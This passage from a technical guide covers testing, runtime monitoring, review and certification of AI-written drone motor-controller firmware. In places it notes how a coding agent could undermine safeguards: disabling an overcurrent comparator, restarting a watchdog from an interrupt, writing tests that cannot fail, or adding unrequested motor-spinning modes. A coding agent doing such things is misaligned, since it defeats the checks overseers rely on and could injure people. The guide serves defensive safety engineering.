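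The motor controller has similar interfaces between its parts. The flight controller and the four motor controllers take different times to start, so one may read a message that another has not filled in yet. After the individual tests, the bench should therefore run all five real boards together without interruption, from connecting the battery through arming, take-off, flight and landing to switching off. It should repeat this run with the boards starting in different orders.

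### First runs on the real motor

The real inverter and motor add conditions that were missing on the bench, including heat, vibration and electrical interference from transistors switching at high current. The first runs should introduce these gradually. The numbers here are for the example controller, and other machines need their own.

1. Power the board with the motor disconnected, from a supply that delivers no more than 0.5 A. Check that the PWM pins stay off from the moment of power-on and that the current sensors read zero after calibration.

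2. Test the kill switch, which should cut the power to the inverter without any help from the processor. Halt the processor with a debugger while a PWM output is on, then press the switch. If the output stays live, the switch depends on the code that it is supposed to override.

3. Connect the motor, clamped to the bench and without a propeller. Set the controller's current limit to 3 A, turn the motor slowly, and check its direction. Compare the measured current with the simulated one.

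4. Fit the propeller and run the motor on its stand inside a cage. Raise the current limit in steps, for example to 6, 12 and 20 A, and examine the recording after each.

5. Mount all four motors on the drone and remove the propellers. Check the position and direction of each motor, the response to a lost radio link, and the kill switch on the remote control.

6. Fit the propellers and tie the drone down, or fly it on a short tether in a cage. Raise the throttle slowly and look for growing vibration.

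7. Hover close to the ground for a few seconds. Extend the time, height and speed one by one.

The current limits should be stored settings, so raising them does not require a new binary. If anything unexpected happens at any stage, the tester goes back to the bench and reproduces it there before trying again. A repaired binary starts again with the bench tests.

A current-limited supply helps protect against wiring faults. *The Quad That Vanished*, a guide from the drone retailer Unmanned Tech, recommends a "smoke stopper" at first power-up for the same purpose. But the supply does not protect the transistors from a brief surge, because capacitors on the board store energy. A 1,000 µF capacitor charged to 24 V can push 30 A into a short circuit for 100 µs and lose only 3 V. The comparator therefore has to work from the start, with its trip level lowered for the first runs.

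Without a propeller, the motor has much less inertia and almost no load, so the same current accelerates it much faster. A speed loop can therefore behave well without a propeller and badly with one, or the reverse. This stage is mainly useful for finding wrong wiring, direction and scaling before there is a propeller that could cut someone.

DeCamp's *Autonomous Drone Buildout* describes what can happen when someone skips these stages. In this 2026 hobby project with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the software had already flown in simulation. DeCamp then built a real drone, screwed on the propellers, carried it into the backyard and raised the throttle. Two propellers flew off, and the drone tipped over with the other two still spinning. DeCamp had not mapped the kill switch on the remote control correctly, so he or she had to run over and pull out the battery.

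The existing autopilot, PX4, flew the drone, and the new software relayed commands to it, so the case is not evidence about AI-written flight firmware. DeCamp traced the failure to a mix-up of propeller and motor conventions, which no simulation of the software would have revealed. Before the second hover, which succeeded, DeCamp required working telemetry, a verified remote control layout and a test with the drone held down and its propellers running.

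A kill switch on a remote control works only if the radio and the flight controller do. Tied-down tests should have a second way to disconnect the battery, placed so that nobody has to reach past a propeller to use it. The checklist in *Build Your Own Drone* (2026) includes checking that every propeller matches the frame's layout and keeping a finger on the kill switch from arming to disarming. Using the switch in flight makes the drone fall, which is another reason to start low and keep people away.

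Some precautions from projects in which a language model commands a drone also apply to testing AI-written control code. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* treats the model as untrusted. The server that relays the model's commands enforces a separate boundary on where the drone may fly and asks for confirmation of dangerous commands, and a human safety pilot supervises the real flights. For new firmware, a computer other than the one under test should enforce the boundary.

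Coding agents can now do part of the hardware testing themselves. Bitcraze's *Embedded development with AI agents* describes an experiment with the company's small Crazyflie drone. A developer who had been copying the drone's logs to the agent by hand wrote a tool that lets the agent load firmware, restart the drone, read its messages and measured values, and change its settings. In the published example, Claude Code followed the developer's instructions to add a variable showing free memory, load the new firmware, and confirm that the variable appeared in the drone's list.

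Such a variable is useful in a long run, where steadily shrinking free memory points to a leak. But the agent confirmed only that the variable existed, not that its value was right, and this check did not require the drone to fly. Bitcraze calls the tool an experiment and says a human still needs to be involved.

An agent that can change settings and load code at any time can also start a motor by mistake. While the agent is working, the propellers should be removed, the power supply should be limited, and the kill switch should have no connection to the agent's computer. The agent's access should end before anyone fits the propellers, so that the drone flies with the firmware and settings the tester last checked.

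## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Bench testing can't rule out rare failures, so the motor controller's code may still contain an error when the drone takes off. A runtime monitor can limit the harm from such an error, and it can be much simpler than the code it watches.

### The Simplex arrangement

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of the best-known design, the Simplex architecture. A main controller that nobody has fully verified computes the commands in normal operation, while a backup controller continuously computes a safe alternative. A monitor checks the state of the plant, and a switch selects which of the two commands reaches it.

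On a drone, the main controller could be an AI-written navigation program. The backup would only level the craft, brake and hover, and the monitor would check the distance to the edge of the permitted area. In the motor controller, the main controller could be an agent's fast current loop, and the backup could be the slower loop at 0.5 V/A, which has a stability proof.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control. If it hands control back as soon as the drone is safe, the main controller may steer the drone toward the edge again, causing the two controllers to alternate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this chatter can wear out actuators. A latched switch keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a pilot's decision. After a suspected software fault, latching is usually the better choice because the fault is still there.

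Some systems change the main controller's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching to a backup controller. This gives smoother motion but requires more computing power and an accurate model of the plant.

### Deriving the switching limit

The monitor must trip while the backup can still recover. Suppose a drone flies toward the boundary at 10 m/s, the backup takes 0.2 s to start braking, and it then slows the drone by 5 m/s every second. The drone needs

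$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 2 + 10 = 12\ \text{m}$$

The monitor must therefore trip at least 12 m before the boundary. At 20 m/s the distance is 44 m, so the monitor should calculate it from the current speed instead of using a fixed value.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits. Engineers often shrink this set by a margin that covers the most the state can change between two checks. A barrier certificate for the backup, if they have one, can define the set.

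The 12 m figure also assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed until it brakes, but a faulty main controller may be accelerating it. At 5 m/s², the drone would reach 11 m/s during the 0.2 s delay and need 14.2 m in total. If the monitor checks the position only every 0.1 s, the delay can reach 0.3 s and the distance 16.5 m. A position error of 2 m raises the distance to 18.5 m, about 50% more than the original 12 m.

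For a complicated machine, such a formula may be impossible to write down. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation and switch to the backup when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. The simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In these designs, if the backup's latest plan fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. The guarantee then depends on the checking code and its model of the machine. A motor controller with 8,500 clock cycles per pass has little time to run either.

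### Watchdogs, plausibility checks and current trips

Simpler devices can do without a backup controller if switching off is safe.

A watchdog timer is a counter that resets the processor unless the program restarts the count in time. The program should restart it only after every task has reported that it ran. In the example controller, the telemetry task could check for reports from the current and speed loops every 10 ms and then restart a 15 ms watchdog. An agent might instead restart it in a timer interrupt, which can keep running after the main program has hung, so the watchdog would never reset the processor. Some watchdogs also trip when the restart comes too early, which catches a program stuck in a short loop.

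A watchdog detects missing activity, so it does not catch a program that computes wrong values on schedule. It is also too slow to protect the transistors. If a PWM output sticks on, the current can rise from zero to 30 A in 125 µs, long before the 15 ms are over. The reset is itself a hazard in flight, as noted earlier.

A range check rejects values that no working sensor would return, and a plausibility check compares a reading with other information. For example, the current in the motor model can't change by more than 12 A in one pass, so a jump of 20 A means a faulty sensor, a short circuit or a lower inductance than the engineer assumed. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking for missing "heartbeats", the regular signals that show a component is still running. None of these checks would catch a current reading that is always 10% too low.

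For a current trip, the calculation resembles the one for braking distance. The trip level must lie below the limit by the amount the current can rise before the outputs switch off:

$$I_{\text{trip}} = I_{\text{max}} - \frac{V}{L}\,t$$

If a fault begins just after a reading, the software detects it 50 µs later and may need another 20 µs to switch the outputs off. At the 0.24 A per µs calculated earlier, the current can rise 16.8 A in those 70 µs.

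| Protection | Reaction time | Highest safe trip level at 100 µH | Highest safe trip level at 50 µH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software check once per pass | 70 µs | 13.2 A | No level is safe |
| Hardware comparator | 5 µs | 28.8 A | 27.6 A |

A software trip at 13.2 A would stop the motor at less than half its permitted current. The comparator avoids this because it doesn't wait for the processor. Software is fast enough to catch slower dangers such as overheating.

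Even a 5 µs response can be too slow. A short circuit in the motor cable might leave only 2 µH of inductance, and the current would then rise 60 A before the comparator acted. Protection against such a fault has to work within a microsecond, and some of the chips that drive the transistors include it.

Firmware often configures the comparator, so a coding agent can disable it by setting the wrong trip level or by clearing the trip on every pass. Fixed resistors can set the trip level instead, and some microcontrollers can lock these settings until the next reset.

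### Generating a monitor and proving its code

A more elaborate monitor is a program and can have bugs too. NASA's Copilot is a language for describing monitors that compiles to C. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes a NASA project that writes a drone's requirements in FRET, the tool mentioned earlier, and turns them into Copilot monitors.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) explains the process using a thermostat as an example. The monitor averages the last five temperature readings. It calls one function if the average is below 18 °C and another if it is above 21 °C. The generated C program keeps the five readings in an array and has a `step` function, which the surrounding application calls for each new reading. The application's programmer writes the two functions that turn the heating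 on and off.

A compiler bug could make the C program behave differently from the description. Proving the whole compiler correct would have taken years, so the team built CopilotVerifier, which checks each generated program separately. It translates the description and the C program into logical formulas and proves that both start with the same values. It then proves that if they agree before a step, they also agree after it for any new reading. It also proves that both call the same functions with the same values. By induction, the two agree for as long as they run. For the thermostat, an automatic solver has to prove 5 conditions for the start and 44 for the step.

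CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot, some of which could corrupt memory. Another bug made the sign function return 1 instead of 0 when its input was zero. A monitor that used this function to detect climbing could have reported a climb during level flight.

The proof still relies on the C compiler. CopilotVerifier checks the program at a low optimisation setting, and users may choose a higher one for the flight version. For decimal numbers, it normally shows only that the specification and the program perform the same operations in the same order, so it would not reveal a rounding problem. It also doesn't show that 18 °C is the right limit.

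NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones carrying monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. The monitors read status messages from other components and warned of dangerous mode changes in advance, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, the team had to supplement the proof with randomised tests and memory measurements to show that the monitors' running time and memory use were bounded, and with more randomised tests to show that they would not crash. Such tests can miss the slowest case, but the generated code has no loops or recursion, which makes it well suited to static timing analysis. The monitors only gave warnings, so the flights provide no evidence about switching to a backup controller.

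### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) covers aircraft functions that are too complex for the usual assurance process or were not developed to aerospace standards. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. The developer has to determine the safe boundaries and how much of the function's behaviour the protection covers. ASTM requires the protective components to meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. Much of the rigorous work therefore moves from the main controller to the monitor, the switch and the backup.

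*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns against treating the monitor as part of the complex function. If the two share one assurance level, either that level is too low for the monitor or the complex function has to meet the monitor's higher level, at much greater cost. A monitor that a coding agent adds to the main program has this problem. A stray write elsewhere in the program could also change the monitor's limit.

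ASTM's architecture also allows several backups. A drone's boundary monitor might request a hover while its battery monitor requests a landing, so the switch needs an order of priority. Testing has to cover combinations of monitors as well as each monitor separately.

### Auto GCAS in service

The strongest field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US F-16 fighters in 2014. Here the unverified "main controller" is a human pilot. Auto GCAS predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

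In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS began the recovery as the instructor called "recover" over the radio for the third time, and the aircraft pulled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives a lower and probably earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, so they have an interest in these counts, but it is hard to explain how a fighter with an unconscious pilot could recover from a dive without it. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy is now adopting it too.

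Before Auto GCAS entered service, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule from the bench tests, the chance of failure per recovery was probably below 0.2% under those test conditions. That figure doesn't cover dives in which the system should have acted but didn't.

The system's first requirement is to do no harm, its second is not to interfere with the pilot, and only its third is to prevent collisions. For example, it must not act during landing or refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

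The developers measured how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

### Does the main code matter less?

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that the main function may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they don't affect safety. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious. They agree that the main controller no longer has to meet traditional safety standards and that changing it doesn't require a new safety proof, but they think some confidence in the main controller is still needed even with a monitor.

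A simple calculation supports the more cautious view:

$$\text{accident rate} = \text{rate of dangerous situations} \times \text{chance that the protection fails}$$

Suppose the main code steers the drone toward the boundary once in 10 hours, and the monitor and backup fail once in 1,000 such cases. The drone then crosses the boundary about once in 10,000 hours. If better code makes the same mistake once in 1,000 hours, the drone crosses about once in a million hours. Reducing the main code's error rate by a factor of 100 therefore reduces crossings by the same factor, with or without a monitor.

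The monitor mainly reduces the amount of testing needed. Directly supporting a claim of one crossing in 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours of flight without a crossing. Showing that the protection fails at most once in 1,000 cases takes 3,000 trips without a failure, which a bench can complete in just over eight hours at ten seconds each. About 30 more hours can confirm how often the main code causes trouble.

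The multiplication is valid only if the protection fails no more often in real dangerous situations than in the tests. A strong wind, for example, can push the drone toward the boundary and also weaken its braking. A delivery drone will also fail some of its deliveries if the protection trips and stops it every 10 hours.

The claim is therefore partly right. Weaker evidence for the main code is enough where the monitor enforces a limit, but any behaviour that limit doesn't cover still depends on the main code and its tests. This helps with a coding agent because the evidence for the monitor can remain valid when the agent rewrites the main code. That requires a monitor the agent can't change and hardware that the main code can't block.

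### Ariane 501 and other ways monitors fail

The Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the switch run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. The original design protects against faults in the main controller, but not against failure of a shared processor or operating system. *S3A* (2012) describes a version with the backup and the switch on a separate chip, but this does not protect against failure of a GPS receiver or power supply that both chips use. The motor's comparator works without the processor but uses the same current sensor. If the sensor reads 10% low, a comparator set to trip at 28 A trips at about 31 A.

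On its first flight, number 501, in June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance units, one active and one backup, to measure its position and motion. Both ran the same software, which came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after engine ignition, a number became too large for its 16-bit integer. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

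The official inquiry board found that the designers had mainly considered random hardware faults. An identical spare helps against those because two units rarely break at the same moment, but it does not help against a software error because both units make the same calculation. The faulty code was not needed after lift-off. A backup that a coding agent makes by trimming the main code can also repeat the main code's errors. The experiments with separately written programs showed that writing the backup from scratch reduces shared errors but does not remove them.

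A monitor can also trip too late because the machine has changed. If a tailwind or a weak battery reduces the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 14.5 m to stop and overshoots the boundary by 2.5 m. If a monitor trips too often, people disable it or loosen its limit.

Sometimes nobody specified the property that matters. For example, a monitor that only checks whether a drone stays inside a boundary won't stop it from descending into a crowd there. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) argues that failures often come from incomplete or wrong requirements, and recommends monitoring the assumptions too. For the drone, that could mean a warning when the wind exceeds the speed the engineer assumed when calculating the braking distance.

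Finally, the backup may start from a bad state. Suppose the motor's backup includes an integral term and runs in the background. Its commands can't correct the error it is summing, so the sum grows to its 24 V limit. When the switch selects the backup, the first command can raise the current by 12 A in one pass. A common remedy is to set the sum at the moment of switching so that the first command equals the voltage already on the winding.

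### Measuring false and missed trips

To measure missed trips, the tester replaces the main controller with a deliberately bad one. On the HIL bench, it can fly the simulated drone at the boundary at different speeds, with different winds and battery levels. A trip counts as missed if the drone crosses the boundary, whether the monitor stayed silent or acted too late:

$$\text{missed-trip rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which the drone crossed the boundary}}{\text{runs in which it would have crossed without the monitor}}$$

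As in the other bench tests, the drone's true position in the simulator determines the result. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* reports that no aircraft left the permitted zone in 110 trials that tried to force it out. By the 3/*n* rule, the missed-trip rate could still be as high as 2.7%.

False trips show up in ordinary operation with a good controller. For each trip, the tester can repeat the scenario in simulation with the monitor switched off. If the machine stays within its limits, the trip was unnecessary. The tester can also try a new limit on recorded flights. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes how the aircraft maker Volocopter used the same core monitor on log files, in HIL tests and in test flights, changing only an adapter layer.

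Very small error rates matter when a monitor checks often. A monitor that runs on every pass of the current loop makes 72 million checks an hour. If noise causes a false trip in one check out of a billion, the motor stops about once every 14 hours. Requiring several bad readings in a row removes most of these false trips but delays real trips. For the boundary monitor, waiting for three readings instead of one adds 0.2 s, so at 10 m/s it must trip at least 2 m farther from the boundary.

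The tester should therefore measure both rates at several settings, so that whoever chooses the final limit can see how many more false trips would come with a lower missed-trip rate. Zheng and colleagues likewise use test results to set the thresholds in their proposed Simplex layer for machines with AI components.

The protective devices need their own fault injection tests. The tester disconnects the monitor's sensor, cuts its power and stops its processor, checking each time that the machine enters a safe state. To test the watchdog, the tester can use a command that makes each task hang in turn. A debugger is less suitable because many chips can pause the watchdog while the debugger halts the processor. To test the comparator, the tester can simulate an overcurrent and use an oscilloscope to measure how long the outputs take to go off, which must not exceed the 5 µs in the calculation.

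Tests should start the backup from the worst states in which it may have to take over, such as a steep tilt at full speed with a nearly empty battery. Some tests should also run in service, because a failed comparator can go unnoticed for months until the motor needs it. The firmware can check the comparator with a test signal at every start, before letting the pilot arm the drone.

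## Human review and sign-off

The motor controller now has requirements, proofs, timing measurements, bench recordings and a tested monitor, but a person still has to decide whether to release it. Reviewing the code and signing off on its release are separate jobs. The reviewer looks for defects and needs to know C, the chip and the motor. The signer judges whether the evidence as a whole justifies release, and may never read most of the code. In a small company one engineer may do both jobs, preferably on different days, because someone who has just found and fixed many defects can easily feel that the code is ready for release.

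### What a signature covers

Nobody can attest that firmware has no defects. A signer can attest to something narrower:

> The binary with this checksum meets R1 to R8 under the listed assumptions, according to the attached evidence. I know the listed open faults and accept the remaining risk for flights over empty ground.

A checksum is a number computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anything in the file changes. If a coding agent rebuilds the firmware after the reviewer signs it and the new binary differs, the checksums no longer match and the signature no longer applies.

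To make this statement honestly, the signer needs the requirements and the names of the people who decided trade-offs such as the one between R4 and R5. The signer also needs the full test record, including failed and discarded runs, the assumptions behind each proof, the timing results for this binary, the reviewers' findings and the open faults. A list of the AI-written parts should name the model and include its instructions. The agent's summary can't replace these records, as the overlooked faults in EmbedGym showed.

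### How safety standards scale the evidence

Three standards cover much of review and sign-off, although regulators require none of them for most small drones. DO-178C applies to aircraft software, ISO 26262 to cars, and IEC 61508 to industrial equipment. All three require more evidence when a failure would do more harm.

DO-178C has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. The number of objectives a project must meet rises from 26 at level D to 62, 69 and 71 at levels C, B and A. The required tests change too, as this code for R6 shows:

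```c
if (motor_temp > 100.0f && in_flight)
    current_limit = 15.0f;
```

At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test with a hot motor in flight is enough. At level B, they must also make the whole condition false, which a test with a cold motor on the ground does. Both tests would pass even if the agent had written "or" (`||`) instead of "and" (`&&`). At level A, the tests must show that each part of the condition can change the result by itself. This requires testing a hot motor on the ground and a cold one in flight, and either test would reveal the mistake.

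ISO 26262 assigns a safety level using three scores: how severe an injury could be (up to 3), how often the situation occurs (up to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to control (up to 3). The standard's table in effect adds these scores. A total of ten, as for a car that steers itself off a motorway, gives the highest level, D. Each point less lowers the level by one until ordinary quality management is enough.

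IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and level 4 fewer than 10⁻⁸. The failure-free 3,000-hour run described earlier supports a rate of 10⁻³, which is 100 times too high even for level 1. The standard therefore also prescribes development and checking techniques for software at each level.

Traceability is a common demand. For R5, it means linking the sentence about 250 ms to the function that measures the gap between commands, and that function to the bench tests with gaps of 240 and 260 ms. Engineers also trace code back to requirements, which is especially useful with coding agents. If an agent has added a calibration mode that spins the motor at start-up, engineers will find no requirement for it, and someone has to justify or remove it.

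The standards also require independent checks. At level A of DO-178C, someone other than the author must perform the checks for about 30 of the 71 objectives. Under IEC 61508, an independent person can assess a level 1 system, but a level 4 system needs an independent organisation. ISO 26262 requires the assessor at level D to come from outside the department that releases the product. If an engineer has an agent write both the code and its tests, it is sensible to treat the engineer as the author of both, so another person has to check them.

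### When a tool needs qualification

Qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool is reliable enough for a stated use. In aviation, DO-330 describes how to do it. A team has to qualify a tool if they plan to rely on its output without fully verifying it, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

A code generator needs no qualification if the team fully verifies its output, because that output goes through the same reviews and tests as a human programmer's code. Teams commonly treat compilers this way, since they test the compiled binary. But a team using an unqualified coding agent can't skip any check on the grounds that the agent "usually gets it right".

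Qualifying the agent would be much harder. At the strictest level of DO-330, the tool needs requirements, a design, source code and tests almost as rigorous as those of the flight software. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters that nobody can trace to requirements. The provider may also replace the model, and the same instruction can produce different code on the next run. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls such qualification "currently not feasible". Seres's company sells AI tools for process assurance, so this judgement is somewhat against its interest.

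The rule also covers agents that check code. If an agent's review replaces a human review that DO-178C requires, the team has to qualify the agent because it relies on the agent's output. With a machine-checked proof, the team relies instead on the proof checker, a conventional program that can be qualified.

ISO 26262 similarly requires teams to assess whether a tool could introduce or miss an error and how likely they are to notice. If they would very probably notice, the tool needs no qualification.

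### What regulators have published on AI-written code

Most published guidance on AI in aviation covers machine-learned functions inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises runways. Code that a language model wrote differs because the finished aircraft contains ordinary software and no model.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* mainly covers learned functions, but two of its points also apply to AI-written code. Responsibility stays with the designer, since AI "is not accountable for anything". The FAA also made the use of language models in software development and testing a research priority, noting that they could do better than error-prone manual work but may also invent material. It planned a policy asking applicants to disclose any AI in their systems or used to write their documents, and a memo on AI used to develop airborne equipment.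 Drafts of both were due in late 2024. As of 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

News about the FAA and AI can refer to the agency's own use of AI. For example, according to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, the agency's administrator named certification projects as a possible application in November 2026.

Europe's aviation regulator comes closest to a direct answer in a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) states that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This approach applies the logic of DO-330 to AI, but it is not binding.

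EASA's proposed regulation doesn't fill the gap yet. It covers systems that learn from data, and according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, generative AI will follow later. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

Standards bodies are also still working on standards for AI. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety applications, lists the draft standard ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI planned for the end of 2026. As of late November 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have issued requirements specifically for flight code written by a language model. A manufacturer therefore has to meet the existing standards in full and should discuss its use of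 agents with the regulator early.

### How many defects readers find

Careful reading can find many defects. In 1976, Michael Fagan reported on formal inspections at IBM, in which a team prepared, then met to go through the code. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), the inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines, compared with 8 for unit tests. If inspection came first, this comparison overstates its advantage, because the tests had fewer defects left to find.

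Review speed also matters. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed records from a training course in which engineers reviewed their own programs. They concluded that reading at most 200 lines an hour is effective. Code reviews at this speed found more than half of the defects but missed the rest, even though the engineers knew the programs well.

Everyday code review is lighter than Fagan's inspections and has different aims. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that code review works best on problems that make code hard to maintain, and that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change. A fault in the last file of a large change is therefore more likely to be missed.

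*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The researchers selected the two groups separately, so these numbers do not give a detection rate. Reviewers more often missed a defect when the change touched many directories or when they had already done many reviews, and more often caught one when the review took longer.

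Many teams limit the size of a change for this reason. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too many, and cites studies in which reviews of smaller changes were more effective. But in a controlled experiment, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) found that when a change was split into coherent parts, reviewers reported fewer false problems but found no more real defects. Large changes may be hard to review partly because they are complicated, and splitting them doesn't make them less so. Splitting is still worthwhile because false reports waste time.

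### Reading AI-written code

People may trust AI-written code too much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code differently when it is labelled as AI-generated. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they read four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but each section was labelled as AI-generated for some participants and unlabelled for others.

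Participants spent more time on sections labelled as AI-written, up to 60% more for complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people skim code because it came from AI. It also doesn't show that the extra time helps, because the researchers planted faults but did not measure how many each person found.

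Fourteen participants used the prompt shown in the label, either as background or as the requirement to check the code against. Checking against the prompt is risky for firmware because if an engineer's prompt asked for a limit of "30 A RMS", the code may match it and still break R1.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which participants who knew that AI had written a short piece of code searched and checked more, and also had a higher mental workload. Khojah and colleagues cite another study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. That habit is dangerous if the same agent wrote the tests. Seres gives an example of a generated test for a temperature conversion that gets its expected value by calling the function under test, so it can never fail.

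Outside the laboratory, the bigger risk may be that nobody reads the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people probably caused it. The rate was below 30% among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once.

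Fewer reviews don't necessarily mean more defects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had told its developers to double their output. After making an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix within a week than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The data don't show which change caused each bug, and a week is too short for a fault like the clock overflow to show up in a product.

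Reviewers also get less preparation than before. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of surveyed developers agreed that code authors now discuss a design less before submitting code, and 15% disagreed. Code review is a late stage to discover that a drone's motor controller needs a different safe state in the air than on the ground.

Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reports a survey finding that verification has not kept pace. However, the share in the headline does not measure unreviewed code, because a team that ships AI-written code may have reviewed every line.

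### Whether anyone still needs to read the code

In July 2026, Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, wrote that he no longer read any of the code his agents produced, because reading it would cancel out their speed. He constrained the agents with unit tests, mutation testing, coverage targets and other measures, and reported very high confidence in the result. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reports that Martin has since backed away from this set-up.

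Seemann sees no inherent barrier to software development run entirely by language models, as long as it produces fewer errors than people do. He initially asked how anyone could know that unread code is correct, but conceded that reading code was never foolproof. However, he points out that test suites fail most often because of missing tests, and that some errors would remain. If an error hurts someone, Seemann expects a court to hold the person who signed the release responsible, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

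*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) goes further than Martin and argues that mandatory human review should end. People approve agent-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval adds little. They also can't keep up, because if an agent writes 2,000 lines a day, reviewing them at 200 lines an hour would take a person ten hours. Monperrus wants independent agents to review the code and to involve people only when the agents are uncertain or the risk is high.

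The argument about volume is convincing, but the evidence that agents can take over review is weaker for firmware. Monperrus relies heavily on a benchmark of repairs to Python libraries, which has no deadlines, registers or motors. To guard against missed defects, Monperrus proposes having several models agree, but the experiments with separately written programs showed that models share some of their errors. Monperrus also keeps human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person is legally accountable. A drone's motor controller is high-risk because a failure could drop the drone on someone, so even on this view a person should approve it.

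The best argument for reading critical parts line by line is that tests and proofs start from the requirements, whereas a reader can notice that R1 to R8 never specify the direction of rotation, or that a comment doesn't match the code below it. Reading is also practical if the critical part is small. The example controller has about 800 critical lines, which take about four hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Martin's approach is much more reasonable for the telemetry format than for the code that switches the transistors.

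### Rules in open-source projects

In open-source projects such as the Linux kernel, a "Signed-off-by" line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under its licence, not that the code works. The kernel's guidance on coding assistants forbids agents to add this line. A human has to review the AI-written code, add the line and take full responsibility for the code. An "Assisted-by" line names the model and tools.

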